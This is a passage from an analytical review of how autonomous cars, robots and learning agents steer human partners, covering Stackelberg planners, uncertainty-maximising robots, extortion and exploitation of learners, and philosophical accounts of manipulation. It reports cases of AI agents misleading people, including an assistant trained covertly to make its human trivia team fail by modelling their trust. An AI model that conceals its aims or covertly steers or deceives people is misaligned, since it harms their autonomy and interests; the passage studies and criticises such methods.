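They tested the claim on a planning method for autonomous cars. Such cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way, which made them defensive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes account of how other drivers react to the car. Let u_R be the car's sequence of actions and u_H the driver's, and let R_R and R_H be their total rewards. The car chooses the plan u_R that

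maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)), where u_H*(u_R) is the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H).

The car works out the driver's best response to each plan, then picks the plan whose response suits the car best. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds. To predict the driver's responses, the car needs to estimate the driver's reward from recorded driving. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this reward as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. Training looks for weights under which the recorded driving earns close to the highest possible reward.

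*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car whose tactics nobody programmed. It merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The paper reports that such a car is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles.

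A small example shows what the method assumes. Suppose a driver is travelling at speed 10 and scores points equal to their speed, minus 100 for a collision. The slower the driver goes, the higher the car scores. If the car merges, the driver can brake to 4 and score 4, or keep going, hit the car and score −90. The model predicts that the driver will brake, so the car merges.

The driver brakes only because they expect the car to stay where it is. If they think it will stay with probability q and otherwise get out of the way, keeping going is worth 10 − 100q on average, which is more than the 4 they get from braking whenever q is below 6%. A driver who has learned that the car always gives way can therefore ignore the merge, which makes the car the follower even though it still plans as the leader.

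### Drivers learn to get past

In Sagheb and colleagues' experiment, 45 people took part online and ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver and lost reward for collisions. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose whether to yield or try to pass.

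People passed the car more often in their last encounters than in their first (Z = −5.8, p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where people rarely yielded even at the start. Those who drove in the simulator got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings. They had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so better control of the simulator probably does not explain the change. But no comparison group met a car with no aim of slowing them down, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at driving near another vehicle.

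Influence faded in the experiment, but the fixed model may not have been the cause. The car's objective was also myopic, because it solved a new game at every encounter. Its interests also conflicted with those of the participants, who lost points by yielding and so had good reason to look for ways to avoid yielding. In the two-convention example, a partner who has moved to B earns 2 a round and would lose by going back to A, so the influence would last even if the agent's model never changed. None of Sagheb and colleagues' studies with people tests a case in which the person gains from the change.

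### Keeping people uncertain

The 2022 paper's remedy was to make robots harder to predict. One method adds random noise to the robot's actions, and another rewards it for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. The most successful method in simulation rewards the robot for keeping people unsure of its aims. It maximises

R_R + λ · H(b),

where b is the person's belief about the robot's aims, for example about whether it is trying to avoid collisions. H is the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If a person thinks it equally likely that the car is or is not trying to avoid collisions, the entropy is 1 bit. If they are 90% sure either way, it is 0.47 bits, and if they are certain, it is zero. The robot can't observe b, so it assumes that people update their beliefs by asking which aims would best explain what it has done.

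Sagheb and colleagues simulated five kinds of driver, including one that copied the participants' driving in their first four encounters and one that copied their last four. The car with the belief bonus slowed all five significantly more than the standard Stackelberg car or the noisy one did.

They then tried the belief bonus on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The standard drone always gave way at the same distance. The drone with the bonus switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was close. Each participant met each drone 25 times. The standard drone spent significantly more time reversing to let people through than the drone with the bonus did (p < 0.001).

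The drone experiment is weaker evidence about lasting influence than it appears. The standard drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). How long a drone reverses also depends on its own rule for giving way, not only on what people do. The main test treats repeated crossings by the same 11 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The 2025 paper reports the same experiment again, as a test of a simplified version of its framework, so the two papers together provide only one drone result.

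### Modelling how people's responses change

The framework that Sagheb and colleagues published in 2025 uses their two-layer model, in which a person's strategy z changes by rules φ that can themselves change. The robot plans with a state that has three parts,

xₜ = (sₜ, zₜ, φₜ),

where s is the physical situation. The robot can see s but has to infer z and φ, which makes this a mixed-observability Markov decision process. It keeps a probability for each possible combination of z and φ, updates these after every human action, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over all the encounters.

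Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities that a driver is a follower, who brakes for 90% of merges, or a leader, who brakes for 20%. If the driver does not brake, the probability that they are a follower falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The car may then be better off staying in its lane. An action can be worth taking because it reveals how a person responds, or because it keeps them responding that way. The Stackelberg method is a special case in which φ is absent and z is the car's own plan, which the model assumes the driver already knows.

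In one simulation, the driver began as a follower and became a leader if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the past six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to following. A car that merged every time would succeed at most four times before the driver changed roles, but one that merged in three of every six encounters could continue indefinitely. Over 100 encounters, the car using the new framework slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg car did and had fewer collisions. But it had an advantage because the researchers had defined φ for it as leading or following, the same two roles they had programmed into the driver.

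*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) also lets the driver's role change, in a planner meant to persuade drivers at intersections. The paper demonstrates the planner only in simulation.

In the best test of the framework with people, 20 participants drove in a simulator against a standard Stackelberg car, a Stackelberg car with added noise, and a car using the framework. They met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. In both settings, participants made significantly less progress against the framework's car than against either of the others (p < 0.001). The framework's car also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants found it harder to predict than the others and felt that they had to change their driving more.

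People found ways around the influence of both Stackelberg cars as they gained experience. The noise may have failed because small random movements do not hide whether a car will eventually give way, which is what the driver in the merging example needs to know.

The evidence that the framework's influence lasted comes mainly from examples of driving at the start and end of the experiment. The significance tests compare averages over all encounters, so a car that slowed people more from the first encounter would also have done well on them. The study also doesn't show whether the benefit came from modelling how people change or from planning beyond a single encounter, because the framework did both and the Stackelberg cars did neither.

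### When fading protects the person

The drivers in these experiments lost points when they yielded, so learning to get past the car was a way to protect themselves. A method that keeps its influence over people like them prevents them from using what they have learned.

The belief bonus does this by keeping people uncertain about whether the robot will avoid hitting them. In the merging example, even a 7% chance that the car will hold its position makes the driver brake. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions, and that their own robot may "mislead" people instead. Such concealment is also a common mark of manipulation. Designers don't have to ask for it explicitly, since *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) found that misleading actions emerge when a robot plans assuming that people trust it.

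People can benefit from being able to anticipate an agent's responses. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), participants' costs fell as the AI adapted to them faster, while the AI's costs stayed about the same. One explanation is that a fast-adapting AI acts as a follower, so the person can lead by working out how it will respond. Making the agent unpredictable would remove that advantage.

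Sagheb and colleagues argue for regulating influence on the grounds that robots will change how people behave whether or not anyone plans it. Even a car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it. They point to recommendation systems, which can change people's preferences over time, often to their detriment. If a robot ignores its long-term effects, nobody will be controlling them. Their motivating examples are also more benign than their experiments. One is a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit. A driver who learns to get past it escapes a restraint that protects other people.

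This is a good argument for modelling long-term effects, but it does not justify making influence last in every case. How a robot uses the model depends on its reward. A designer could use the same predictions to find the behaviour that leaves people driving most safely, or to avoid changing their habits at all. The reward in the driving experiments contained no speed limit, so it did not represent the speed-limit example. The car earned as much reward for slowing a careful driver by a given amount as for slowing a reckless one, and it would have earned still more if the driver had reversed.

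People sometimes adapt to exploit an agent rather than to defend themselves against it. If a self-driving car always gives way, other drivers can bully it, and its passengers lose time at every junction. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the car punish such drivers. Punishing others usually lowers the punisher's own score too, so the method looks for behaviour that deters the other driver while preserving as much of the car's score as possible. In an experiment with a virtual car, this policy discouraged people from bullying it. Punishment can preserve a car's influence without concealment, because a threat deters people only if they understand what will trigger the punishment.

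A designer can also reduce the conflict itself. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars go from driving too conservatively to driving too aggressively as they get better at optimising their own objectives. It adds a penalty to the car's objective for any loss the car causes another driver. In the merging example, the car gains 6 points by slowing the driver from 10 to 4, and the driver loses 6. If the driver's loss has weight w, the merge is worth 6 − 6w to the car, so the car does better to stay in its lane when w is above 1.

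## Who gains when a partner is steered

The designers of a courteous car need a baseline from which to measure another driver's loss. The default course, in which the agent only adapts, provides one. Let ΔA be the agent's total reward when it steers minus its total on the default course, and let ΔP be the same difference for the partner. Steering can then pass or fail three tests:

- The agent gains if ΔA > 0.
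- The total rises if ΔA + ΔP > 0.
- Neither party loses if ΔA ≥ 0 and ΔP ≥ 0.

An agent that maximises its own reward steers its partner whenever it expects to gain, whatever happens to the partner. The car in the merging example passes only the first test, because the driver loses as much as the car gains. All three tests use the partner's initial payoffs, which is a problem if steering also changes what the partner values.

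### Two conventions with unequal payoffs

In the original two-convention example, steering passes every test because both parties earn 14 instead of 10 over ten rounds. The table below changes only the payoffs from convention B, and the partner still switches to B permanently after seeing three B moves.

| B pays the agent / the partner | Agent's total | Partner's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
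| Default course (A throughout) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 / 2 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 / 0.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 / 0.5 | 28 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 / 1.2 | 14 | 8.4 | 22.4 |

If B gives the partner 0.5, the agent has the same reason to steer as before, but the partner loses 6.5 points. It loses 3 while the two are mismatched and another 3.5 because B gives it less than A. Staying with B still makes sense for the partner because, once the agent always plays B, the partner earns 0.5 by matching it and nothing by going back to A.

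If the agent gets 4 points from B, the total rises by 11.5 and the partner loses just as much. The agent could give the partner 6.5 points and still be better off, but its objective doesn't reward this.

Adding the two totals also assumes that a point is worth the same to each party. Multiplying all the agent's rewards by ten would not change its behavior, but in the 2 / 0.5 case the combined total would rise by 33.5 instead of falling by 2.5. Checking that neither party loses avoids this problem because it doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's.

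The last row shows that the length of the game matters to the partner too. The partner prefers B, worth 1.2, to A, worth 1, but it needs more than 18 rounds to make up for the three mismatches. An agent that needs only seven rounds to come out ahead will steer in games too short for the partner to benefit.

### The advantage of committing first

An agent that plays B until its partner follows is committing to a move, like the leader in a Stackelberg game. A leader can also commit to a random mixture of moves, and its reward from the best commitment is called the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this value is never lower than the leader's reward in any Nash equilibrium of the game and is often higher. The follower has no such guarantee. In the 2 / 0.5 game, both playing A and both playing B are equilibria, and the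 leader picks the one that is worse for the follower.

A commitment works only if the follower believes it. An agent that cannot announce its strategy can build a reputation instead. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) explains that if a long-lived player always takes the Stackelberg action, the short-lived players it meets come to expect that action and respond accordingly. The long-lived player's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value as its discount factor approaches 1.

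Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested two ways of leading a learner. Their Bully strategy always plays the move

i* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, j*(i)),

where M₁ gives the leader's payoffs and j*(i) is the follower's best response to move i. Bully played 30,000 rounds against Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience. The researchers averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds.

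In the assurance game, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns 2. Two simple Q-learners often settled on defecting and averaged 1.43. When Bully played a Q-learner, it always cooperated, the learner came to cooperate too, and Bully averaged 2.85. In this version of Chicken, both players earn 3 if they swerve and 1 if they go straight. If only one swerves, that player earns 1.5 and the other earns 3.5. Two Q-learners averaged 2.45, while Bully always went straight and averaged 3.38.

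The learners moved at random 10% of the time, and half of those moves matched what they would have done anyway. From this we can calculate that the learner facing Bully earned about 2.95 points a round in the assurance game and 1.48 in Chicken. Bully therefore left the learner about 1.5 points better off in the assurance game and about 1 point worse off in Chicken.

Littman and Stone's second strategy, Godfather, uses a threat. It picks a pair of moves that gives each player more than their security level, which is the most a player can guarantee whatever the other does. It plays its half of the pair as long as the partner plays the other half, and otherwise holds the partner to their security level. In the prisoner's dilemma this is tit-for-tat. Against a learner that could remember its own last move, Godfather scored 2.95 a round, close to the 3 for full cooperation. A learner without that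 memory could not connect the punishment with what it had done, and Godfather averaged only 1.38 against it.

In Chicken, Godfather earned about 0.4 less than Bully against the learner with memory. But two Godfathers would cooperate with each other, whereas two Bullies would keep crashing. Littman and Stone also note that a follower might defend itself by convincing the leader that the follower cannot recognise the consequences of its own actions, because threatening it would then be pointless.

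Godfather's offer can still leave the partner worse off than it would be by default. In the 2 / 0.5 game, the partner can guarantee itself only 1/3 of a point a round, by playing A a third of the time and B otherwise. Convention B gives the partner 0.5, more than that guarantee, so Godfather could enforce B even though the partner was getting 1 before.

### Extortion

A leader can also make its own moves depend on the partner's in a way that fixes how they divide any gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose such a division in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without the other's agreement. An extortionate strategy enforces

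V² − P = s(V¹ − P),

where V¹ and V² are the average payoffs of the extortioner and the partner, P is the payoff when both defect, and s is between 0 and 1. The partner can change the size of the gains but not its share of them.

The simplified prisoner's dilemma used to explain LOLA shows how this works. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates a fraction q of the time, the agent gains (2 − a)q over mutual defection and the partner gains (2a − 1)q. Dividing one by the other gives

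s = (2a − 1)/(2 − a),

which does not depend on q. At a = 0.6, s is 1/7, as in the earlier example of extortion. At a = 0.8 it is 1/2, and at a = 1 the two share the gains equally. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, likewise give equal payoffs as an example of what a player can enforce on its own.

If both parties would otherwise have defected, extortion passes all three tests, because both gain. If they would otherwise have cooperated, an extortioner with a = 0.6 lowers its partner's payoff from −1 to −1.8. The tests don't measure how fairly the parties share a gain, so an agent can pass all three while keeping most of it.

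People care about how the payoffs are divided. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, without telling them that their opponent was a computer. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but never aimed to earn more than the partner. Against every program, a student would have earned the most money by always cooperating.

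Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but their €0.192 and €0.208 a round was less than the €0.235 and €0.237 the generous programs earned. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and in 68% with generous partners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. Refusing cost them money, but it cost the extortioner more. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10% less often reduced the student's payoff by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents.

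This resistance depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The result with informed players is more relevant to AI agents, since people usually know when they are dealing with one. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners who could win a bonus for finishing ahead refused to soften, and their partners gave in. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion was also profitable when one player had more power than the other.

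### Exploiting the way a partner learns

A leader can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value if its partner learns in a predictable way. Deng and colleagues studied learners with low regret, which they define as

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ (rᵢ,ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is what the learner earned in round t and rᵢ,ₜ is what it would have earned from action i in that round. A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Under mild conditions, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any such learner. It can get more from some learners that are mean-based, which means that they nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most so far.

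The game they use to prove this is below, with the agent's payoff first and one very small payoff set to 0.01.

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Middle | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment is to play Top and Bottom equally often, which earns the agent 0 on average. Suppose the agent instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left would have earned the partner 5 points, Right 0 and Middle −500, so a mean-based partner plays Left. After about five rounds of Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's and the partner switches to Right. Middle now earns the partner 1 point a round, but its total takes the remaining rounds to rise from −500 to 0. The partner therefore keeps playing Right, and the agent earns 2 points a round,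 or about 990 in total.

The partner earns about zero but has no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Yet if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned about 495 more. Deng and colleagues measure this kind of mistake with swap regret, which compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another. If a learner's average swap regret also shrinks to zero, the agent cannot do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds for every no-regret learner with only two actions.

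A no-swap-regret learning rule protects the partner from being led through a sequence of outdated lessons, but the agent can still commit to a strategy that is unfavourable to the partner. In the 2 / 0.5 game, the agent gets its Stackelberg value of 2 a round by moving such a partner to B.

The agent also has to find the right commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find it against a mean-based learner can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the number grows only polynomially, so the better-protected learner is easier to lead. Leading is less reliable with several partners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an agent facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

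### Steering people for profit or for fairness

People do not follow a known learning rule, but an agent can train against a model of how they choose. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choices in a task. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one to steer it. They call the second network an adversary even when its goal is to help. They tested it on new people recruited online.

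In their first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which could hide a reward. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The researchers trained the model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

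The second experiment showed that an adversary can have some effect without observing the individual. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols, and placed more of them toward the end. The model was based on data from 770 people. Another 139 people made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001).

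The trust game is the most useful of the three for seeing who gains. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any amount to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a model of investors on data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random, then used it to train two adversaries. MAX earned reward for its own profit, while FAIR lost reward in proportion to the gap between the two players' final earnings. They tested MAX on 209 people and FAIR on 155. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR left a significantly smaller gap than MAX or the random trustee (p < 0.001 for both).

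Both adversaries built trust early. When someone invested very little, even MAX might return 75% to encourage them. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR later repaid in proportion to the investment. A person who sent 10 units got back about a third of the tripled amount, which left each player with about 20 at the end of the round. An investor may therefore learn little from the first few rounds about which trustee they face.

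A rise in the total would not distinguish them either, because every unit invested adds 2 to the total, whoever ends up with them. If an investor puts in all 20 units every round, and the trustee returns half for four rounds and nothing for the other six, the investor finishes with 120 units and the trustee with 480. Without any investment, the investor would have kept 200 and the trustee would have had nothing, so investing triples the total but leaves the investor 80 units worse off.

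FAIR's objective also has a gap, because it rewards only equality and gives the agent no reason to prefer a larger equal share. If a person invests 5 units and gets nothing back, each player ends with 15. If the person invests all 20 and gets half of the tripled amount back, each ends with 30. FAIR earns the same reward in either case, although both players are better off in the second.

A partner may also be wrong about whose interests the agent serves. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) put an AI assistant in a team with three people answering trivia questions together. The people did not know that the assistant's aim was to make the team fail. It learned how their trust in each teammate changed and used this to influence the group's decisions. The assistant harmed the team both when it used a model of trust based on earlier psychological work and when it used one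 learned from data.

### When the reward is shared

Many of the collaborative tasks discussed so far give both parties the same reward, so ΔA equals ΔP and the agent can gain only if the partner gains too. Whether this justifies steering depends on what the reward measures and what the agent knows.

The shared reward may leave out some downsides for the partner. Suppose B scores 2 for each party, but the partner has to work harder to play it and the score doesn't count that effort. Steering gives the partner a score of 14. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.8 points a round, the partner's real total is 7 × 1.2 = 8.4, which is less than the 10 it would have had with A. The partner is worse off if the effort is equivalent to losing more than about 0.57 points a round.

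Designers should add missing harms to the reward, but they can add only the ones they know about, and people may notice fatigue or lost skill long before anyone measures it. An agent that only adapts can also harm people if its reward is incomplete, but a partner who is free to choose can avoid a harm that the agent ignores, perhaps by staying with A. Steering takes away some of that protection because it is aimed at the partner's choice.

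The agent's model of the partner may also be wrong. If the partner needs eight B moves to switch instead of three, and the agent keeps playing B, each earns only 4 over ten rounds. Dezfouli and colleagues found that their adversaries depended heavily on having the right model. The adversary trained on the human model got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but got a Q-learner to do so only 55.2% of the time. For an adversary trained on Q-learners, the rates were 73.4% with Q-learners and 58.1% with the human model. Steering makes such errors more likely, because it can push people into situations that are missing from the data. Dezfouli and colleagues warn of this and suggest retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary.

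An agent with a shared reward loses as much from a mistake as its partner does, so on average it has good reason to be careful and to stop when steering fails. Individual partners can still lose. If half of all partners can switch, which is above the 3/7 threshold for ten rounds, the agent does better on average by trying to lead everyone. But the partners who cannot switch end up with 7 instead of 10 because of a risk they did not choose to take.

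Finally, the partner may know something about the task that the agent does not. It may have kept to A because it knows that B requires a part that will run out after round five. If the agent moves the partner to B permanently, each earns 2 in rounds four and five and nothing afterwards, for a total of 4.

One reply is that an informed partner will refuse to move, and the agent can learn from the refusal. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that B is better. It expects a partner to refuse 20% of the time if B is better, and 90% of the time if B is worse and the partner knows it. After one refusal the agent should be about 67% sure, and after two only 31%. This works only if the agent treats a refusal as possible evidence about B. In the table-carrying robot's model, a refusal is evidence only that the person is less adaptable. A robot with that model would give way to this person and then try to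 lead the next one to the same bad option.

If the reward really is shared, the agent can also ask its partner before it starts to lead. Asking would reveal the missing part without three mismatched rounds, if the partner can explain what they know and the agent can understand the answer.

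## When steering counts as manipulation

Comparing a partner's outcome with the default course cannot show whether steering was manipulative, because an agent can manipulate a partner to their benefit or harm them without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats what counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, because then they could not cite manipulation as the reason an act is wrong.

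### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Philosophers disagree about what else sets it apart.

One account is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising is supposed to. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the counterexample of a political candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. He manipulates the voters, but his plan depends on their reasoning because they have to infer that he shares their beliefs.

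A weaker version of the account requires only that manipulation interfere with reasoning. Gorin offers a counterexample in which a man stands to inherit from his cousin, who believes that life would not be worth living without God. The man gives his cousin the best arguments for atheism he can find, intending that the cousin will kill himself. The cousin thinks the arguments through calmly and acts on his own considered beliefs. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments. If he is right, an agent that never tells its partner anything false may still be manipulating them.

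Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This covers much more than lying. In one example, it is Gretel's turn to choose a restaurant, and Hansel sulks so that she will give his choice more weight than it deserves.

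Another of Noggle's examples resembles opponent shaping. According to a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students paid attention only when he stepped toward the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation because conditioning gave Skinner a desire to move that did not match any reason he thought he had.

Noggle's account has trouble classifying nagging as manipulation. A teenager who keeps asking for a new phone need not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion in a parent, who may give in just to have some peace. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but argues that it fails. Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards apply. If a robot misreads which tray has room and convinces a person that it is right, the person ends up with a false belief that the robot's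 own information supports. That is manipulation if the belief only has to be false, but not if the influencer has to regard it as false.

Nagging fits a third account, in which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but finds it awkward to refuse. Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, though, because a liar may put no pressure on anyone. Some pressure also doesn't seem manipulative. A customer who says she will shop elsewhere unless the price comes down is pressuring the seller, but most people would call this bargaining.

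In more recent work, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake. Under this definition, pressure is manipulative when the target gives in against their own better judgement. The seller who lowers the price because a smaller profit is better than none has made no mistake, and so has not been manipulated in this sense.

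A fourth account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that online manipulation can cost people money but more deeply harms their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. They count an influence as hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Guilt trips are the standard counterexample, because people often know what the other person is doing and give in anyway.

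Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, similarly argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. But this does not describe a guilt trip well. A son who visits his mother because she has made him feel guilty may have heard no good reason to go, and he could have stayed at home. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept the counterexample and treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation rather than a requirement.

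### Incentives in a causal diagram

These accounts were written with people in mind, but an AI system may influence someone without its designers intending it. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how researchers could measure each axis, and do not combine the four into a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which has decision nodes for the agent's choices, structure nodes for relevant facts about the world, and utility nodes for whatever the training rewards. Arrows show which nodes affect which others. The agent has an instrumental control incentive for X if a path of arrows leads from its decision through X to its utility.

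In the two-convention example, one such path is

A₁ → z₂ → R₂,

where A₁ is the agent's first move, z₂ is the partner's latent strategy in round two, including how many B moves it has seen, and R₂ is the reward in that round. An agent that adds up its rewards over many rounds has an incentive to control z₂, because later rewards depend on it. For a myopic agent choosing its first move, R₂ is not a utility node, so the path does not lead to anything the agent values. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that chooses posts, which change the user's state and so affect how much reward the system can earn later.

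The diagram shows that influence could affect the reward, but not whether it is worthwhile. The same path exists whether the partner needs three B moves or eight, although steering over ten rounds earns 14 with the faster partner and only 4 with the slower one. The diagram also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A tutoring program rewarded when students learn has an incentive to change their beliefs, and it would be useless without that incentive.

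An agent may also fail to act on an incentive. LILI's ordinary reward favoured the detour that kept its speaker's code steady, but LILI learned to take the detour and then stopped taking it. A language model may also manipulate someone when its objective gives it no incentive to, because it has learned to imitate manipulative text. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at the whole training setup, including the data.

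The diagrams are hardest to draw where they would be most useful. Whoever draws one must decide where a user's beliefs end and their preferences begin, and the system may represent the world in quite different terms than the diagram does. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

### What it means for a policy to intend something

Carroll and colleagues use intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

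They discuss two more exact definitions. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's version is roughly that an agent intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, defines what it means to intend a result. The system must

1. have alternatives to the action,
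2. be able to observe whether the result occurs,
3. foresee that the action will cause it, and
4. benefit from it.

The third condition is hard to check for a trained policy. An autonomous car that calculates a driver's best response before it merges predicts that the driver will brake. M-FOS learned by trial and error which behaviour earned the most reward over a partner's whole learning run, and it may contain no prediction of what the partner will learn. If intent requires an explicit forecast, the car's influence is intentional and M-FOS's may not be, even though M-FOS exploits its partners more thoroughly.

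Franklin and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging intent from behaviour alone, whatever computation produces it. One behavioural test draws on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could apply this test to M-FOS by retraining it with a partner whose learning ignores what M-FOS does. If M-FOS then defected instead of playing tit-for-tat, that would be evidence that it had cooperated to shape its partner. A policy that no longer learns cannot adapt in this way, so the test provides evidence about the training process that produced the policy.

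Ashton's conditions can also count a side effect as intended. Suppose pedestrians now avoid the street on the delivery robot's shorter route, which lets the robot move slightly faster. The robot had other routes, and it may foresee, observe and benefit from the pedestrians' absence. The stricter test, which holds the partner's later strategy fixed, does not count this case as steering.

Some philosophers think requiring intent is too strict even for people. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. But a definition that doesn't require intent would include an agent that blocks someone's path once while trying random moves.

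Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account as saying that a manipulator does not care whether their method shows the target a reason to act. This account fits trained agents well, but it may be too broad. None of the steering agents discussed so far was rewarded for showing its partner a reason, so all of them would count as careless, even the one that put a plate where its partner could use it. A related proposal blames designers who take too little care to prevent manipulation.

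### Measuring covertness and harm

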